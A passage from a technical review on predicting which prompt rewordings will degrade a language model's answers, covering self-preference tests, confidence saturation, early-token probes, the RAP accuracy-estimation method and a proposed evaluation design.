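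### Asking the model which wording is better

If a model had some sense of what it finds easy, the simplest way to predict a bad prompt would be to ask it. Cao and colleagues gave a model two wordings of the same RobustAlpacaEval request and asked which would let it give a more helpful, accurate and comprehensive response. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position, and counted how often the model chose the wording on which it had scored higher.

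In a separate test, three of the models rewrote the prompts as they preferred and then answered the rewritten versions. The table shows both experiments, with the average score over the eleven wordings in the last two columns.

| Model | Right choice, all pairs | Right choice, best against worst | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 50.05% | 49.73% | 19.52 | 9.48 |
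| Llama-2-13b-chat | 49.84% | 50.57% | 23.97 | 10.82 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 53.02% | 58.92% | 29.18 | 15.65 |
| ChatGPT | 50.16% | 51.00% | – | – |

Three of the four models scored very close to 50%, or chance, on every comparison. They may have chosen mostly by position, since a model that always picks the first wording would score exactly 50% when each pair is shown in both orders.

Llama-2-70b-chat may have been slightly able to tell better wordings from worse ones. It ordered 53.02% of all pairs correctly, which is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would have a standard error of about 1.2 points over 100 requests. But that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between the model's preferences and its scores. At a score reliability of 0.25, even a perfect judge would get only 67% of the pairs right. When comparing only the best and worst wordings of each request,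 the model was right 58.92% of the time. That is less than two standard errors above chance, because one pair per request gives a standard error of about 5 points.

Rewriting lowered the average score by 10 to 14 points, roughly half its original value, and the worst score fell to about 1 for all three models. Llama-2-70b-chat's best score fell by only 5 points, from 54.86 to 49.80, so some of its rewrites worked nearly as well as its best original wordings. Cao and colleagues conclude that changing prompts without test data to check them can make a model's answers worse.

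The rewriting test doesn't isolate a model's judgment, because the model also has to preserve the request. It could drop a detail, add a requirement or start answering the request instead of rewording it, and any of these would lower the score. Cao and colleagues don't report checking whether the rewrites kept the meaning. The preference test is better evidence, because people had already checked both wordings in every pair.

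### Asking the model whether it can answer

Llama 3.1's self-evaluation on PromptSET was poor for a different reason, since it predicted success for almost every prompt. The table shows how often each model predicted success when the answer was right and when it was wrong, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model asked | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, wrong |
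|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Mistral-NeMo | 77% | 72% | 69% | 67% |

Mistral-NeMo was more cautious but hardly better at separating successes from failures. The percentages are the same, to the nearest point, whether the models were predicting Llama 3.1's answers or Mistral-NeMo's, so neither model seems to have had any information about its own abilities that it lacked about the other's. Similarly, Ashuach and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, probes on another model's hidden states predicted success as well as probes on the answering model's own.

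A yes-or-no prediction is also of little use for comparing wordings. If a model outputs yes for 97% of the prompts, it will output yes for all ten wordings of most questions, so those wordings will be tied.

A confidence score could break those ties if it varied enough. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, although the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a confidence below 50.

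Cacioli set criteria in advance for a usable signal, including that a model must express low confidence in more than 5% of its wrong answers. All seven models failed the screen. Their AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few lower confidence ratings still carried some information. Cacioli also found that questions that were harder for the models as a group received lower average confidence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.50. Each question had only one wording, so this result again compares different questions.

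The models stated their confidence after answering, so this isn't a pre-execution signal, and a model asked beforehand would have less to go on. The result also depends on how the prompt asks for confidence. Cacioli tried a second prompt that told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" into ten levels, without reasoning or explanation. Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, probably because the prompt never told them to answer the question and they replied with only a confidence level. A careful reader could have predicted this failure, unlike most of the differences between wordings in RobustAlpacaEval.

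### Larger and newer models

These results come from models that are small or several years old. Cao and colleagues' judges date from 2023, and only the largest Llama model did better than chance. Cacioli's models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Cacioli cites research by Kumaran and colleagues in which the larger Gemma 3 27B expressed graded levels of confidence that the probabilities of its answer tokens didn't fully explain. Larger models may therefore be better judges of their own prompts, so these results don't establish that a current frontier model would also score 50%.

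Repeating the preference test with a current model would require new scores, because the test compares the model's choices with its own results, but it would not require access to the model's internals. Scoring several answers per wording would keep noise from hiding a modest ability to pick the better one. The test should also limit how long the model reasons about its choice, since long reasoning could take more computation than answering both wordings.

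## What a useful predictor would have to capture

Each failed signal points to something that a working predictor would need. To warn someone about a wording, a predictor would have to:

1. Capture the joint effect of this model, this question and this wording. Models barely agree on which wordings are bad, so a general list of bad phrasings won't do.
2. Know the sign of any familiarity effect for the request at hand, since lower perplexity went with better answers for about half of the requests and worse answers for the rest.
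3. Learn from scores averaged over several answers per wording, because one graded answer may be mostly noise.
4. Score well within questions, and on questions that were not in its training data. Otherwise it may only recognise hard questions or remember familiar ones.
5. Beat predictors that need little or no training, such as the prompt's length, its distance from the original wording and the question's difficulty.

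### The joint effect

For a single model, one can write the score on question q under instruction w as

score = μ + a_q + b_w + c_qw + noise

where μ is the overall average, a_q is how easy the question is, b_w is how good the instruction is in general, and c_qw is how well the instruction suits this particular question. Probes that forecast failure mostly learn a_q, which is the same for every wording of a question. Gonen and colleagues' method of choosing instructions by perplexity aims at b_w. Someone rewording one request needs b_w + c_qw, and both may change with the model.

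*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how specific c_qw can be. It tested how strongly irrelevant numbers in physics problems affected two models' answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive to them in 70 of 140 problem families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 32, with 25 families in common. The paper concludes that sensitivity "belongs to a pairing of model and problem". That is only partly right, because two unrelated sets of these sizes would share only about 16 families by chance. Most of the families that affected Llama also affected Qwen, but warnings based on Qwen's results would have been false alarms for Llama in 45 of the 70 families.

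The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, as when a problem whose answer was 6.928 N·m also mentioned 6.9 N·m. Over the whole set, closeness to the answer barely correlated with sensitivity (0.074), so the effect came from a few near matches. A predictor would need at least a rough idea of the answer to detect such a number, because nothing in the prompt's style would reveal it. A paraphrase that moves a number or a name could conceivably have a similar effect, although adding a misleading number is not rewording.

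### The sign of the familiarity effect

Suppose perplexity correlates with quality at +0.5 for some requests and −0.5 for others, and a predictor guesses the sign correctly for a share s of requests. Its average correlation with quality is then (2s − 1) × 0.5, which is 0 if it guesses at random, 0.25 if it is right for 75% of requests, and 0.36 if it is right for 86%.

None of the perplexity studies tried to predict the sign. Liu and colleagues come closest to a rule when they suggest that familiar phrasing helps less on tasks that require precise wording. One could test this by having people rate how much precision each request needs, then checking whether the ratings predict the sign on new requests.

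### How strong the predictor must be

If a predictor's scores and the true quality of the wordings are jointly normal, with correlation r within each question, the wording the predictor ranks lowest of eleven will be, on average, 1.59 × r standard deviations below the mean true quality.

No one has measured r for a promising signal. As a hypothetical value, take 0.36, the correlation that Fu and Barez found across requests between hidden-state distance and loss of quality. With Llama-2-70b-chat's average win rate of 29.18 and standard deviation of 15.61, the flagged wording would have an average win rate of

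29.18 − 1.59 × 0.36 × 15.61 ≈ 20

Cao and colleagues report 9.38 for the worst wordings, so the predictor would get less than halfway from an average wording to the worst one. It would pick the better of two wordings about 62% of the time and identify the worst of eleven for roughly one request in five.

The same predictor would be more useful for finding good wordings than for avoiding the worst. A user who discards the wording flagged as worst and picks at random from the other ten gains only about 0.9 points on average, while one who picks the wording with the highest predicted quality gains about 9.

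The calculation treats all of the variation in scores as real. If only a quarter of the variance is real, the true standard deviation is 7.8 and the flagged wording's true win rate is about 25. The 9.38 would also be misleading, because part of each low score was bad luck. If evaluators reran the lowest-scoring wordings, those wordings would average about 24.

### The cost of running the wordings instead

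An evaluator with no predictor can run some of the wordings and keep the lowest score. If the evaluator chooses k of the eleven at random, the chance of including the worst is k/11, so running nine gives an 82% chance and reaching 90% takes ten.

Finding a fairly bad wording takes fewer runs. The table uses Cao and colleagues' average lowest scores for Llama-2-70b-chat. The last column gives the correlation a predictor would need for the wording it flags to fall as far below the mean as the average lowest score, assuming scores are normally distributed.

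| Wordings run | Chance of including the worst | Average lowest score | Correlation needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 21.01 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 27% | 17.48 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 36% | 15.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 45% | 13.95 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.93 | 0.97 |

A predictor with a correlation of 0.36 is therefore worth about as much as running and grading one extra wording, because the evaluator can run the flagged wording once instead of running two at random. This saves almost nothing if the answers are a few words long and a program can grade them, but it saves more if the answers are long or people have to grade them. The comparison also makes running look better than it is, since the lowest measured score is partly luck, as noted above.

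An ordinary user can run several wordings of a prompt and still not know which answer is best. Even a weak predictor could help someone who has no way to grade answers.

### Reading the first few dozen tokens

If the prompt alone gives too little information, a predictor could wait for the model to start answering. This requires running the prompt, but it may still take much less compute than generating a full answer.

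The most encouraging result comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, such as whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer. An automatic check removed answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

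On 1,164 questions, the probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (AUROC 0.740, 95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). Combining the probabilities of the generated tokens with simple facts about the question gave 52%.

Programs that used only the visible text did about as well as the probe. One that used word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier had an AUROC of 0.719. This kind of early warning may therefore not need the model's hidden states.

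Much of the signal seems to come from how soon the model commits to an answer. Kirin scored all 237 available pairs with probes that had not been trained on the question being tested. The probe was right in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, and in 52% of the others. The model may have been committing early to a wrong answer, which would show in its opening words.

The result did not clearly carry over to other settings. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

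Bulut's near-chance results within mathematics problems are less encouraging. But the few strong signals there seemed to come mostly from answers given without reasoning, so both studies are consistent with early tokens mainly showing when the model is about to answer too soon.

Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance. A baseline predicted eventual success using only the problem's text statistics, topic and difficulty level, and the model's identity. Adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so there was no reliable gain, but a moderate one could not be ruled out.

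Zhou and colleagues found that a model's certainty in its first tokens helps identify hard questions but is close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Certainty near the end of an answer separates them better, though certainty over the final answer's own tokens reached a within-question AUROC of only 0.633. The early signal is useful for deciding how many answers to generate. Zhou and colleagues stopped sampling once 32 answers had a sufficiently confident opening, or after 256 answers. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82%, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%.

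All of these studies compared answers that differed by random sampling, and nobody appears to have tried the method on rewordings. Reading 48 tokens under each of eleven wordings would take 528 generated tokens, slightly more than one answer at Kirin's limit of 448. That would be worthwhile if the 74% carried over to rewordings. It might not, because a bad wording could lead to an orderly answer to the wrong question. However, the opening of an answer often shows how the model has interpreted the request. In the spam example, a reader who knew the right verdict could probably spot the error within a sentence.

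### Reading the finished answer

Telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question remains difficult even after the answers are complete. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates whether a finished answer is right without access to the model's internals, with a within-question AUROC of 0.726. That is no higher than Kirin's result from 48 tokens, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

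Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, report a higher figure for diffusion language models, which generate code by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence instead of writing from left to right. Their probe compared attempts at the same programming problem and reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.842 for DiffuCoder-7B. Three features of the experiment make this weaker evidence than it looks:

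- The probe used hidden states from the last revision step, when the code was essentially finished.
- The comparison covers 95 attempts at 19 problems. A random ranking would have a standard error of about 0.07 on a test this small.
- Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores that they report, which raises the figure somewhat.

The probe also had little or no advantage over the model's own confidence. The paper's text reports an AUROC of 0.838 for a measure based on the entropy of the token probabilities and 0.798 for another confidence score. The paper's table lists 0.798 for the entropy measure, so either the text or the table is wrong, but 19 problems are too few to establish a difference from the probe with either figure. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model tested on 56 problems, the probe reached 0.677 and the model's confidence 0.703.

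The probe detected more than coding style. Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe distinguished the changed programs that still passed their tests from those that failed, with an AUROC of about 0.68. But this is information about the code, and a predictor of bad wordings would have to anticipate such errors before the model made them.

### Estimating accuracy from a few scored examples

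An instruction that will serve many inputs can also be tested on a few inputs with known answers. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) proposes a version that needs no answers. It reports that prompts whose outputs change more easily tend to be less accurate, so sensitivity can stand in for accuracy, though measuring it still requires running the prompts.

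Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, estimate accuracy from scored examples together with earlier results on similar tasks. They treat each input as a coin toss that the prompt passes with an unknown probability θ. After a passes and b failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × θ^a × (1 − θ)^b

where P(θ), the prior, describes which accuracies were plausible before the test. To see what the prior should look like, they measured 700 short programs and 700 prompts on about 100 inputs each. Most of the programs were either always right or always wrong, while many prompts were nearly right. Three passes are therefore good evidence that a program works but say much less about a prompt.

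Their method, RAP (Retrieved Approximate Prior), builds a prior for each case:

1. Take the scored examples and find the most similar tasks in a collection whose answers are known.
2. Find the five prompts in the collection whose successes and failures on those tasks best match those of the new prompt.
3. Turn each of the five prompts' results into a prior, weakening it if it disagrees with the new prompt's results on the scored examples.
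4. Update each prior with those results and average the five.

Suppose the new prompt passes all three examples. With a flat prior, its estimated accuracy is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%. Now suppose a matched prompt passed 60 of 100 similar tasks. RAP caps the weight of any prior at 40 observations, here about 23.9 successes and 16.1 failures. After the three passes, the estimate is 26.9/43, or about 63%. The lower estimate is more cautious because a prompt that is right 60% of the time will pass three examples in a row about 22% of the time.

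Zheng and colleagues tested RAP on 60 combinations of prompt, model and way of running it, covering exam questions, coding and simulated household tasks. They compared each estimate with accuracy on 200 other inputs. RAP did better than both a flat prior and a prior built from the whole collection, even when the collection had no tasks from the same field. Its advantage was smaller with GPT-5-mini than with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Similar text can also mislead it, since chemistry and engineering questions look alike but had different patterns of accuracy.

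RAP reduces the need for scored examples more than it reduces the number of runs, because matching prompts by their successes and failures requires running the new prompt on the similar tasks too. Building the collection for all the experiments cost about $300.

The test's prompts differed mainly in whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning, so it also didn't cover close paraphrases, which take many more examples to tell apart. The two instructions from the earlier example were right on 70% and 60% of inputs, and the evaluator would need about 200 scored inputs for that difference to exceed two standard errors.

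### A test that would settle the matter

No published test meets all five requirements, but researchers could extend the experiment proposed earlier for the code probe to do so:

1. Collect 500 questions whose answers a program can check, including facts, mathematics and code. A short pilot, with answers that don't count towards the labels, should remove questions that the models always or never get right.
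2. Write ten rewordings of each question, and have two people confirm that each one keeps the meaning before any model answers it.
3. Run at least two models eight times on each of the 5,500 wordings, which takes 44,000 answers per model. The label for a wording is the share of its answers that are correct.
4. Train on 300 questions and keep the other 200, with all their wordings, for a single final test.
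5. For each test question, correlate the predictions with the labels over the eleven wordings, then average the correlations. Also record the average label of the wording that the predictor flags as worst.

A predictor that ranked wordings at random would have an average correlation of zero, with a standard error of about 0.02 over 200 questions. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.25, eight answers together have a reliability of 0.73, and a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as about 0.31. The researchers can estimate reliability by comparing each wording's first four answers with its last four. They should also use this split to choose the worst wordings on one set of four answers and score them on the other, so that bad luck doesn't make those wordings look worse than they are.

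The baselines should include the prompt's length and perplexity, the hidden-state distance used by Fu and Barez, the measures of changed words and word order used by Wahle and colleagues, and a small text classifier trained on the same 300 questions. Length should be measured as a signed change, so that longer and shorter rewordings can have opposite effects. A difficulty score that ignores wording will give all eleven wordings of a question the same value, so its pairwise accuracy must be exactly 50%. Any other result would mean there is a mistake in the scoring.

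Kirin's corrections to earlier work show how such comparisons can go wrong. In one case, answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test data. In another, a scorer that compared two answers learned to prefer whichever came first. Kirin also found that compressing thousands of hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features all but erased the simple features, so the combined probe was not a fair test of what the hidden states added. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards solved this. Another result was significant or not depending on how a computer broke ties when dividing the questions, so the researchers should fix the exact split in advance.

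They should also set the rule for success. Following Bulut, they could resample whole questions to compute an interval for the predictor's lead over the best baseline, and require that the interval exclude zero. To test for the joint effect, they could use a predictor trained on one model's labels to rank wordings for the other model. If it did as well as a predictor trained on the other model's own labels, it would have found features that are bad for both models. If it did clearly worse, that would suggest it had learned something specific to the first model.

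A useful predictor needs more than a statistically significant correlation. With 200 test questions, an average correlation of 0.1 would be easy to distinguish from zero. But based on Llama-2-70b-chat's figures, a predictor with a true correlation of 0.1 would flag wordings only about 2.5 points worse than average, so it would help less than running a second wording.
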